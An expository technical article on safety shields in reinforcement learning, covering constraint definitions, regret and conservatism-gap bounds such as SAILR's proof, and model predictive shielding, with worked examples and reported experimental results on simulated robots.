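# What safety shields cost a reinforcement learner, and the regret bounds for learning under safety constraints

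## Shields, safety constraints and the benchmarks for measuring loss

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. On a physical machine or a patient, an error can cause serious or irreversible harm. A shield is a component that checks each action the learner proposes and blocks or replaces those it judges unsafe; control engineers usually call it a safety filter. If the shield also blocks safe and useful actions, the learner may never reach the best behaviour that safety allows. Researchers have proved bounds on that loss, and on the reward a learner gives up while it is still learning under a safety constraint. Their theorems use different definitions of safety and different measures of loss, so two results that look alike can guarantee quite different things.

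### The learning problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next states depend only on the current state and action. For a delivery drone, the states might be grid cells and the actions the four compass directions, with wind making the outcome of a move uncertain. A policy assigns to each state an action or a probability for each action. The agent usually does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate them from experience.

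The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps. Much of the theory of safe learning instead uses undiscounted episodes of a fixed length H, after which the agent starts again. The simplest case is the bandit problem, where each round consists of one action and one reward, and the agent's actions do not affect any state.

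### One step of interaction under a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe two places where a shield can enter this loop. In post-shielding, the learner sees the state and proposes an action, and the shield checks whether that action keeps the system in the safe set, meaning the states from which failure can still be avoided. If it does, the shield lets it through unchanged. If not, the shield may substitute another allowed action, the next acceptable action in a ranking the learner submits, or the action of a backup policy that the designers trust. The environment then executes the action and returns a reward and a new state. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from.

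Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, the outflow is 0 to 1 litre a second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The tank is not yet full at 94 litres, but opening the valve then could add 6 litres and fill it before the valve may close again, and no later action is sure to prevent the overflow.

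Finding the safe set therefore means working backwards from failure. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, gives the procedure for a model that treats the environment as an adversary. It starts with the set of failure states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force a move into that set, whatever the agent does. When there are no more states to add, the states left outside form the safe set. The result depends on the accuracy of the model. If the real valve never passed more than 1.5 litres a second, opening it at 95 litres would be harmless, but a shield built on the figure of 2 would still forbid it. In practice, a shield keeps the agent inside the part of the safe set that it can certify.

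Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask of permitted actions. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, but *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it can bias the learning signal, because the reward comes from a different action than the one the learner proposed. The two need not differ in what they permit. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both from a single strategy that lists every action after which safety can still be guaranteed. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) convert each kind of shield into the other. For instance, they turn a post-shield into a pre-shield by offering exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. They count a policy as allowed if the shield never changes any of its choices, so a shield is more permissive, in this sense, the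 more safe policies it allows.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The strictest requirement is that failure never happens. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write this as Pr[sₜ ∉ F for all t] = 1, where sₜ is the state at step t and F is the set of failure states. Any positive probability of eventual failure rules an action out. The water-tank shield enforces this condition, but often it cannot be met. For example, a drone cannot guarantee that it won't collide with another aircraft that flies erratically. Heck and colleagues point out that when nearly every action carries some tiny risk, a shield of this type may block most of them.

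A chance constraint instead caps the probability of failure, requiring that Pr[the trajectory ever enters F] ≤ δ. With δ = 0.05, at most one mission in twenty may fail on average. The cap applies to the whole mission, which makes it awkward to enforce with a shield that checks one step at a time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a task with a failure limit of 0.1 in which the agent can take a certain risky action once without exceeding the limit. A shield that checks at each step only whether the limit can still be met from the current state onward will allow the risky action every time, and an agent that takes it every time will exceed the limit.

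In a constrained MDP (CMDP), each state and action carries a cost, and the expected total cost over an episode must not exceed a threshold: E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ b. Most of the regret theory uses this form, largely because it is convenient. Costs add up just as rewards do, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the form's popularity to the use of a multiplier to combine rewards and costs into a single reward. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies the stricter version, in which the learner's policy must meet the threshold in every episode of training, with high probability.

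The guarantee that the constraint holds "in every episode" limits only the average damage over all the trajectories the episode's policy could produce, so a single trajectory may still be terrible. With a threshold of 1, a policy that does no damage in 99 episodes out of 100 and 100 units of damage in the remaining one satisfies the constraint in every episode. "High probability" covers the risk that the learner's estimates are wrong, but not the risk that an acceptable policy produces a disastrous run.

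*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-action example of the difference between requiring a damage budget to hold with probability one and requiring it to hold only in expectation. Going left earns reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was, while going right ends the episode. If a budget of 4 must hold with probability one, the best policy goes left four times and then right. If it must hold only in expectation, the agent can also go left with probability 0.8 at every step, because the expected damage is 0.8/0.2 = 4. That policy exceeds the budget in about a third of its episodes (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

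Expected cost still bounds the failure probability. If each step spent in F has a cost of 1, the probability of ever entering F is at most the expected cost. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a chance constraint with a cost constraint. A cost threshold of 0.05 thus guarantees a failure probability of at most 5%, but it also excludes some policies that the chance constraint would accept. For example, a policy that fails in 1% of episodes and then spends 50 steps in F has an expected cost of 0.5, ten times the threshold. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a suitable cost constraint implies the probabilistic one but is not equivalent to it. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the cumulative-cost constraint as the more lenient of the two, which is true for generous thresholds but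 not for one as tight as 0.05.

Some theorems bound only the total violation over training, which is weaker than requiring the threshold to hold in every episode. A learner can exceed the threshold by 2 in fifty episodes, stay 2 below it in fifty others, and finish with a total violation of zero. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) uses a "strong" violation that sums only the overshoots, which gives 100 in this example. Strictly speaking, zero violation means that the learner never exceeds the threshold in any episode.

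### Regret, sample complexity and the two margins

Regret is the total reward lost during learning compared with playing a benchmark policy from the start. Over T episodes, it is the sum of V* − Vₜ, where V* is the benchmark's value and Vₜ is the value of the policy played in episode t. The benchmark is usually the safe optimum, the policy with the highest value among those that satisfy the true safety constraint. If the safe optimum has a value of 10 and the learner's policies average 8 for the first 100 episodes and 9.9 for the next 900, the regret is 200 + 90 = 290.

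The growth rate of regret matters more than the total. If regret grows as 50√T, the average loss is 0.5 per episode after 10,000 episodes and 0.05 after a million, so the learner's average performance approaches the benchmark. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss does not shrink. Theorists write Õ(√T) for an upper bound that grows as √T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and Ω(√T) for a lower bound that no algorithm can beat by more than a constant factor.

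Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to return a policy within ε of the benchmark. It typically grows as 1/ε², so if 10,000 episodes suffice for ε = 0.1, then ε = 0.05 takes 40,000. The unit of observation varies between papers. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, count whole episodes in the environment, whereas Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, count single queries to a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Both papers separate relaxed feasibility, where the returned policy may violate the constraint by up to ε, from strict feasibility, where the returned policy must not violate it at all. Strict feasibility applies only to the returned policy and does not limit violations in earlier episodes.

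Two further quantities describe how much room a cost constraint leaves. The Slater margin ρ is the largest slack any policy can achieve. If the threshold is 10 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 4, then ρ = 6. The initial margin d is the slack of the baseline policy, a backup policy known from the outset to be safe. It depends on what the learner knows about the baseline's cost as well as on the true cost. With the same threshold, if the baseline costs 8 but the best known upper bound is 9, then d = 1. When there are several constraints, a policy's slack is its smallest slack on any of them. The initial margin never exceeds ρ, and Zuo and Stradi stress that it may be much smaller.

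A small d limits exploration because the baseline's slack has to cover the risk of trying new policies. Suppose the expected cost must not exceed 10, and a new policy's expected cost could be as high as 14. Under the mixing rule that Zuo and Stradi analyse, the learner picks either the baseline or the new policy at random at the start of the episode and follows it to the end. If the baseline's bound is 9, the learner must pick the baseline with probability 0.8, since 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10. If the bound were 4, a probability of 0.4 would be enough, and the learner could gather data on the new policy three times as often.

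### Where the shortfall comes from

A learner behind a shield may fall short of the unconstrained optimum for several reasons at once. Alshiekh and colleagues observe that pre-shielding amounts to a new MDP with the unsafe actions removed, and Oh and colleagues treat a filter as part of the environment in much the same way. A problem with a fixed shield therefore has an optimum of its own, and the shortfall splits into three parts:

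V(unconstrained) − V(learner) = [V(unconstrained) − V(safe)] + [V(safe) − V(shield)] + [V(shield) − V(learner)]

Here V(safe) is the safe optimum, V(shield) is the best value reachable under the shield, and V(learner) is the value of the learner's current policy. The difference between the unconstrained and the safe optimum is the loss due to the safety requirement, which no algorithm can recover without violating the requirement. The difference between the safe optimum and the best value under the shield is the conservatism gap, for which the next section gives a bound. The difference between the best value under the shield and the learner's value is the loss from incomplete learning. If the four values are 100, 90, 82 and 75, the total loss of 25 consists of 10 from the safety requirement, 8 from the conservatism gap and 7 from incomplete learning. The conservatism gap can be negative,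 but only if the shield is faulty and allows policies that violate the constraint and earn more by doing so.

Whether a loss in reward comes from the safety requirement or from an overly conservative shield depends on how much risk is actually acceptable. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates shielding with a drone that delivers a package among buildings while wind displaces it with a probability of 5%. Under shields with a risk limit of 0.03 or 0.05 over 20 steps, the drone learns a route between the buildings. Under a zero-risk shield, it flies all the way around them and earns a lower reward. The safety requirement accounts for this loss if the operator needs zero risk, but if the operator would have accepted a 5% risk, the loss is a conservatism gap that a more permissive shield would remove.

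Most theorems measure regret against the safe optimum. For Oh and colleagues, this is the best policy that avoids failure for all time; for Liu and colleagues, as for Zuo and Stradi, it is the best policy that meets the cost threshold. Their results therefore exclude the reward lost to the safety requirement itself, and a learner with vanishing regret may still collect far less reward than an unconstrained one. The conservatism gap, however, adds to regret in every episode. With a fixed, sound shield and a gap of 8, regret is at least 8,000 after 1,000 episodes and keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes, T, however good the learning algorithm. Regret of order √T is possible only if the shield has no gap or loosens as data come in.

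## How much reward is lost when a shield blocks the best safe behaviour

A robot has to reach a goal that gives a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies its value by γ = 0.95. The shortest route takes 6 steps along a ledge, and the robot falls on 5% of attempts. A 10-step route over a bridge and a 20-step detour around the whole area are both safe. The designers require that the robot never fall. Their shield uses a cautious estimate of how far the robot can slip, so it blocks the bridge as well as the ledge and permits only the detour.

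The ledge is worth 0.95 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.698, the bridge 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599 and the detour 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358. Giving up the ledge reduces the value by 0.100, which is the loss due to the safety requirement. Giving up the bridge as well reduces it by another 0.240, or 40% of the value of the safe optimum, and this loss is the conservatism gap. A robot that still wanders and needs 22 steps for the detour earns 0.324, so it loses a further 0.035 to incomplete learning, the only one of the three losses that more training can remove.

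### Why regret grows linearly behind a fixed shield

A fixed conservatism gap recurs in every episode, so here it adds about 2,400 to the robot's regret over 10,000 episodes. Suppose the learning algorithm is a good one, whose loss from incomplete learning totals only 2√T over T episodes:

| Episodes | Loss from incomplete learning | Loss from the conservatism gap | Average regret per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
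| 100 | 20 | 24 | 0.440 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2,402 | 0.260 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 240,200 | 0.242 |

After about 70 episodes the gap has cost more than the learning.

If the designers loosen the shield as data come in, the gaps from each episode still add up. Regret can be of order √T only if their sum grows no faster than √T, which is the case when the gap in episode t shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. A gap of 0.240/√t would add up to about 48 in lost reward over 10,000 episodes.

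Regret can look small when the benchmark is worse than the best safe behaviour. Measured against the detour, for example, the robot's regret is only 2√T. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, discuss a similar case from control theory, where the task is to keep a quantity such as room temperature within safe limits. Earlier papers had measured regret against the best safe linear controller, which applies a correction proportional to the deviation from the target. Schiffer and Janson point out that this controller can be far worse than the best safe controller overall, because it reacts equally strongly on both sides of the target even if one limit is much closer than the other. An algorithm may therefore approach the linear benchmark while its regret against the safe optimum grows in proportion to T.

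### A bound from the probability of an override

The gap in the route example is easy to compute because we know every route. For the general case, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proved a bound that depends on how often the shield would override the policy chosen for comparison. Their algorithm, SAILR, trains a policy with a shield and returns it for use without one. They assume that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so no policy has a value above 1/(1−γ), and that the agent receives no reward after a failure.

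The shield works with an estimate Q̄(s, a) of the discounted probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the backup policy μ. It compares this risk with the risk of following the backup policy straight away, and blocks the action if the difference, called the advantage, exceeds a threshold η:

Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η

If the backup policy has a 2% chance of failing from the current state and the proposed action would raise it to 5%, the advantage is 0.03. The shield blocks the action if η = 0.01 and allows it if η = 0.05. Other shields compare Q̄(s, a) with a fixed limit. Wagener and colleagues argue that this can be too conservative in states where the backup policy is likely to fail anyway. A fixed limit may block every action there and hand control to the backup policy, which is no help, whereas the advantage rule blocks only actions that raise the risk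 by more than η.

SAILR trains the learner on a surrogate MDP, in which an override ends the episode with a penalty (−1 in the main theorem). The surrogate and the real environment are identical up to the first override, so the agent can collect data in the real environment with the shield active. When the shield intervenes, the backup policy takes over, and SAILR records that the proposed action incurred the penalty and ended the episode. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise reward on these data without handling a constraint.

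Let P(π) be the override probability of a policy π, meaning the probability that π would at some point choose an action that the shield blocks. Later overrides count for less, with a weight of γᵗ at step t. For γ = 0.99, a 5% chance of an override at the very start gives P = 0.05, and so does a certain override at about step 298. If the learner finds a policy π̂ whose value in the surrogate is within ε of the best possible, then for any comparator policy π*

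V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2/(1−γ) · P(π*) + ε

When the comparator is the safe optimum, this bound limits the reward lost by training behind the shield. Its first term also bounds the conservatism gap. Under the advantage rule, the best policy in the surrogate never triggers the shield, so it earns the same reward with or without the shield.

### The proof

Every policy has a value V in the real environment without the shield and a value Ṽ in the surrogate, and the two differ only because of overrides. In the surrogate, a blocked action yields −1 and nothing afterwards. In the real environment, the same action and everything that follows it would be worth between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The surrogate value is therefore too low by at least 1 and at most 1 + 1/(1−γ) at the first override. Weighting this by the discounted probability of an override gives

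P(π) ≤ V(π) − Ṽ(π) ≤ (1 + 1/(1−γ)) · P(π)

The next step is to split the quantity of interest into three differences:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − Ṽ(π*)] + [Ṽ(π*) − Ṽ(π̂)] + [Ṽ(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The inequality above bounds the first bracket by (1 + 1/(1−γ)) · P(π*). The second is at most ε, because π̂ comes within ε of the best surrogate value, which π* cannot exceed. The third is never positive, because a policy's surrogate value never exceeds its true value. The three brackets therefore sum to at most (2−γ)/(1−γ) · P(π*) + ε, and Wagener and colleagues round 2−γ up to 2.

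The same theorem limits the probability that π̂ fails once the designers remove the shield. If Q̄ is exact and η = 0, this probability exceeds that of the backup policy by at most ε divided by the size of the penalty, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is small relative to the penalty. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1, a learner that falls short of the surrogate optimum by ε = 1 has lost only 1% of the maximum value of 100, but the guarantee allows the failure probability to rise by 1, which rules nothing out. A penalty of 100 would limit the rise to 0.01, but it would also loosen the reward bound by roughly doubling its first term to (100 + 100) · P(π*).

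The safety guarantee also requires the shield to permit at least one action in every state. Otherwise the best policy in the surrogate may trigger an override to collect reward on the way. Wagener and colleagues give an example in which the agent can earn 1 by moving to a state where the shield blocks every action. With a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.99, that move is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, while the safe alternative is worth 0. Without the shield, the same policy fails every time. The advantage rule avoids this problem because the least risky action in a state never has a positive advantage.

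### When the bound is loose

If γ = 0.99, the override probability for the safe optimum is 0.05, and the learner makes no error of its own, the rounded bound allows a loss of 10 out of a possible 100, and the sharper constant gives 5.05. Nearly all of the 5.05 comes from assuming that a blocked action would have led to the maximum reward from then on and that the learner gets none of it (0.05 × 100 = 5).

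A loss of that size is possible. Suppose 5% of episodes start in front of a door to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, those episodes offer no other reward, and the shield wrongly blocks the door. The loss is exactly 5. More often, the agent can take another route. If the detour reduces its reward by 1 before it rejoins the same path, the loss is 0.05, about a hundredth of the sharper bound.

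The bound is useless in the route example. If the bridge begins at the first step, the shield would override the safe optimum in every episode, so P = 1. With γ = 0.95 the bound is 40, or 21 with the sharper constant, although the true gap is 0.240 and no policy is worth more than 1. The bound is this loose because the proof has to allow for a reward of 1 at every step, whereas the goal gives a reward only once. For any γ, the rounded bound is uninformative when P is 0.5 or more, because it is then at least as large as the value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step.

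Since the theorem holds for every comparator, a policy other than the safe optimum may give a better guarantee. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and the safe optimum has a value of 80 but an override probability of 0.3. The sharper bound guarantees only 80 − 30.3 = 49.7, less ε. If another policy has a value of 70 and an override probability of 0.02, the guarantee rises to about 68, less ε. A shield that often blocks the safe optimum may therefore lose little reward if it rarely overrides some nearly optimal policy.

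### What the bound leaves open

To use the bound, the designers would need the override probability of the safe optimum, which they do not know before training. Training does not reveal this probability either. A successful learner finds a policy that rarely triggers the shield, so the overrides in its log dwindle however large the gap is. For example, a robot that has mastered the detour never tries the bridge, so its log would look the same if the bridge did not exist.

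Wagener and colleagues identify two cases in which the override probability is zero. In the first, there is effectively no safety constraint, so the designers can set the threshold high enough to switch the shield off. In the second, the safe optimum never fails, and the shield uses η = 0 with the exact risk of the safest possible policy. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter need not lower the achievable reward. In the route example, a perfect shield would allow the bridge. But if the designers would accept a 5% failure rate, the same shield would leave a gap of 0.100 because it would still block the ledge.

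SAILR can refine its risk estimates with new data, but this step is optional, and the theorem gives no rate at which overrides become rarer. The shield may also prevent the learner from collecting the data that would correct it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that estimates a range for each transition probability and assumes the worst case within it. When data are sparse, the ranges are wide and the shield blocks too much. Suppose an action fails 1% of the time and the limit is 5%. After 100 trials, a 95% confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality extends about 14 percentage points above the observed rate, so a shield that uses the upper end blocks the action. Bringing the upper end down to 5% would take roughly 1,150 trials, which the learner cannot run while the shield blocks the action.

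Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of SAILR in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. SAILR's guarantee depends on the override probability vanishing, but Wagener and colleagues state no conditions under which it does. Wendl and colleagues' own algorithm, SOOPER, makes overrides shrink under further assumptions. They also note that SAILR's guarantee applies only to the policy at the end of training. Performance in earlier episodes may be arbitrarily poor, so the theorem does not bound regret.

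A better backup policy can narrow the gap, because the shield can certify more actions when there is a safer way to continue after them. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains the backup policy alongside the learner. As the backup policy approaches the safest possible policy, the set of permitted actions grows to the largest that the shield's risk limits allow, and in small problems the learner converges to the best policy within that set. Some of the gap may remain because the shield has to divide the total risk among the steps. An even split of a 5% limit over 100 steps leaves 0.05% for each, so the shield blocks an action with a 0.1% risk even if the agent needs it only once. Goodall and Belardinelli call the even split typically too conservative and describe a running budget that deducts only the immediate risk of each step.

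Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG with ProbShield, a method that preserves the optimum under the total risk limit. Both methods were given the transition probabilities. ProbShield's returns were lower in all four test tasks, with 19.0 against 26.3 in one and 0.933 against 1.000 in another. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's larger action space, which makes learning harder. In one of the four tasks, RECREG's measured safety was 0.951, slightly below the required 0.96, so extra risk may explain some of its lead in that task. Both methods met the requirement in the task with returns of 0.933 and 1.000, which suggests that an optimum-preserving shield can lose more reward to incomplete learning than a stricter shield loses by blocking the best safe behaviour.

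### Experiments with SAILR and later shields

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR in 2021 on two simulated robots, with γ = 0.99 and a tolerated failure probability of 0.01. The first was a point robot that earned reward for moving fast along a circle of radius 5 but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. Its backup policy braked to a stop. They estimated the risk in three ways: with a neural network, with an accurate model of the robot, and with a model that had half the correct mass. They ran training with 10 random seeds, each for 500 rounds of 4,000 steps. All three versions had fewer violations during training than the comparison algorithms, which handled safety as a CMDP constraint, and earned more reward and were safer after training.

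The second robot, a two-legged "half-cheetah", earned reward for running forward while one of its links had to stay between heights of 0.4 and 1. Each run lasted 1,250 rounds, and there were 8 seeds. SAILR committed orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than the other algorithms, and its performance afterwards was comparable to that of Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method at the time. One version, with a simple shield that looked one step ahead, had no violations in training, but its policies were consistently unsafe without the shield. Wagener and colleagues think this shield probably left some states without a permitted action, which would void the safety guarantee.

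The theory's safety bound is uninformative for some of the settings tested. The half-cheetah shield that planned 16 steps ahead used η = 0.2, which makes the bound's η/(1−γ) term 20, and a probability can never exceed 1. That shield's good safety record is therefore an empirical finding that the theory does not guarantee. Results also depended on how the shield measured danger. In the main experiments, the risk estimate began to rise before the robot reached the boundary, which made the shield more cautious. When Wagener and colleagues counted only actual violations on the point robot, the version with the accurate model was the only one that remained both safe in training and rewarding afterwards. Larger penalties for overrides lowered reward and raised safety, as the theorem suggests. The experiments compared SAILR with other algorithms rather than with the safe optimum, so they do not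 measure the conservatism gap.

Later experiments suggest how much the loss varies between shields. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares two shields for groups of agents that each see only part of their surroundings. Under the stricter shield, trained policies did only slightly better than random moves because the agents had so little room to move. Under the other, agents often reached their goals and never collided, so the stricter shield's extra restrictions brought no visible gain in safety. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield improved the balance of reward and safety in most tasks, but in a half-cheetah task it lowered safety cost by 81.3% and return by 39.1% relative to a rival method.

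A shield can also leave task performance almost unchanged while stopping only some of the failures. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a shield for robots reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%. Task success was 62.93% without the shield and 61.38% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The robot completed its task safely in 50.43% of episodes with the shield, up from 29.35% without it.

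## How replacing the learner's actions affects learning

Two shields that reject exactly the same actions can affect a learner very differently because they replace those actions differently. For example, one may stop a robot in front of an obstacle, while the other steers it around. If every replacement is itself a permitted action, the choice of replacement does not change the best value reachable under the shield, because a perfect learner would propose the best permitted actions and never trigger an override. But it affects how close a real learner comes to that value, so the losses in this section come mostly from incomplete learning rather than from the conservatism gap.

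### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, introduced a shield for systems with known, deterministic dynamics. At each step, the shield simulates the learner's proposed action, followed by up to N steps of a backup policy. If the backup policy safely reaches a state in which the system can remain at rest, the shield accepts the action, and Bastani calls the state it leads to recoverable. Otherwise, the shield executes the backup policy's action for the current state.

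The safety guarantee follows by induction. A robot that starts at rest in a safe place is in a recoverable state. An accepted action leads, by definition, to another recoverable state. After a rejection, the backup policy takes the first step of a recovery already known to work from the current state, so the next state is also recoverable. The check takes at most N simulated steps per decision, whereas verifying all states in advance can take time exponential in the number of state variables.

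Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. It needs 10 m to stop. With 11.5 m left, holding the speed for one step would leave 10.5 m, so the shield accepts it. Another such step would leave only 9.5 m, so the shield brakes. The learner regains control as soon as the shield accepts one of its proposals, which can happen before the car stops. But if the policy keeps proposing to drive straight on, the shield keeps braking until the car stands just short of the wall. A deterministic policy then proposes the same action in the same state, the shield rejects it again, and the car stays there even if it could have steered around the wall.

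The backup policy also determines which actions pass the test. Bastani points out that if the backup policy could only hold the robot at rest, the resting states would be the only recoverable ones and the robot would never move. A backup policy that brakes well lets the shield allow higher speeds, but braking is still a poor substitute for the learner's action when the task is to reach a destination.

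### Recovery regret

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure the cost of poor replacements with a quantity they call recovery regret:

RR = E[ I(s) · (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π_backup(s))) ]

Here I(s) is 1 in states where the shield overrides the learner and 0 elsewhere. V\*(s) is the value of behaving optimally from state s, and Q\*(s, π_backup(s)) is the value of taking the backup policy's action once and then behaving optimally. The expectation is over the states that the shielded policy visits, weighted by (1−γ)γᵗ at step t.

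Suppose the best behaviour from the car's position in front of the wall has a value of 50, γ is 0.99 and standing still earns nothing. Each step of standing still then loses 50 − 0.99 × 50 = 0.5. If the car starts there and never moves, every step is an override and the recovery regret is 0.5. By a standard identity, the total value lost through overrides is the recovery regret divided by 1−γ. Here that is 0.5/0.01 = 50, the whole value of the task. If such overrides make up 10% of the weighted steps, the recovery regret is 0.05 and the total loss is 5.

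Recovery regret describes a single policy at one point in time. Despite its name, it does not add up losses over training, and it leaves out the learner's mistakes in states where the shield does not intervene.

### Planning a better recovery

In dynamic model predictive shielding, the method that Banerjee and colleagues propose, the backup policy still decides whether a state is recoverable, but it is no longer the first choice of replacement. When the shield rejects an action, a local planner searches for the sequence a₀, …, aₙ that maximises

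R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

while visiting only recoverable states. The R terms are the rewards within the planning horizon, and Q is the learner's own estimate of the value of everything after it. The shield executes a₀ and repeats the whole procedure in the next state. If the planner finds no plan, the backup policy takes over as before.

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the role of Q, the learned value estimate, with an obstacle that the agent can pass equally well on the left or the right. A puddle on the right would lower the reward, but it lies beyond the planning horizon. Q reflects the puddle, so the planner chooses the left. The planner also helps the learner, because after each rejection the algorithm stores the rejected action with a large penalty and the planner's action with the reward it earned. The policy can then learn to imitate the planner's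 recovery.

Their theorem states that recovery regret falls at the rate γⁿ as the planning depth n grows. In any state, the loss from the planner's first action satisfies

0 ≤ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a₀) ≤ 2Bγⁿ + εₘ

where B is the largest error of Q over the states reachable in n steps, and εₘ is the amount by which the planner misses the best plan after drawing m samples. The factor of 2 appears because Q may overrate the end of the chosen plan by B and underrate the end of the optimal plan by B. Discounting shrinks both errors by γⁿ. For a planner that converges to the best plan, εₘ vanishes with probability one as m grows.

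The theorem assumes a perfect deterministic model and a limit on B, which exists if rewards are bounded, Q is continuous, and the states and actions form a closed and bounded set. If Q is within ε of the optimal values everywhere, the bound improves to the order of εγⁿ. If there are instead limits on how fast the value functions change and how far one step can move the state, the bound is of order nγⁿ.

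The proof compares the planner's choice with the optimal plan, so the optimal plan must be one the planner can choose. V\* must therefore be the value of the best behaviour that stays within recoverable states. The planner cannot take a safe route at any depth if the braking policy cannot certify it, and the resulting loss is a conservatism gap.

The exponential rate helps little at practical planning depths. With γ = 0.99, planning five steps ahead lowers the bound by only 5%. Halving the bound takes 69 steps, which means 10⁶⁹ possible sequences if there are ten options per step. The bound is also proportional to B, so at a depth of five, improving Q's accuracy tightens it far more than planning a few more steps would.

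Banerjee and colleagues planned five steps ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which expands the most promising branches first. They allowed 100 expansions with ten sampled actions each, for a total of 1,000 states. The search took 0.4 seconds per overridden step in unoptimised, single-threaded Python. The car in the earlier example would travel 4 m in that time. The number of expansions needed to reach ten states at full depth grew roughly exponentially as they increased the depth from 2 to 9.

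### Results on thirteen tasks

Banerjee and colleagues tested their method on five tasks with fixed surroundings and eight with moving obstacles or rotating gates, using five random seeds for each. They report 76% fewer shield interventions than ordinary model predictive shielding, the next best method, and 29% higher returns. The table gives the results for some of the tasks with moving obstacles or gates, which they ran with two simulated robots, one that could accelerate in any direction and one with two driven wheels.

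| Task and robot | Overrides per episode, ordinary | Overrides per episode, dynamic | Return, ordinary | Return, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thick gates, any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick gates, wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles, any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One gate, any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

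All of the reduction in overrides came from the eight moving tasks, where the average number fell from 90.4 to 21.3 per episode. In the five fixed tasks, neither method needed any overrides after training. The figure for returns understates the improvement. Over all thirteen tasks, the average return was 15.1 with the ordinary shield and 21.3 with the dynamic one. This gap is 29% of the dynamic shield's return but 41% of the ordinary shield's. Most of the difference comes from four tasks, and in one task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the ordinary shield did slightly better.

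The task with two thick gates shows how a backup policy can stall learning. The goal lies behind two rotating walls with narrow openings. Whenever the robot tried to pass through the first opening, the ordinary shield pushed it back out, so the learner got little experience of the area beyond it. By the end of training, most runs could not get past the first gate. Overrides often became more frequent during training because the policy explored less and headed more directly for the goal. With the planner, robots got through early in training, although some were then stuck at the second gate for a long time while Q was still inaccurate.

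On the same task, a planner that looked one step ahead did much worse than one that looked five steps ahead, in both reward and overrides. Looking nine steps ahead made learning faster than looking five steps ahead but led to the same final performance. Choosing the safe action with the best Q-value is therefore not always enough.

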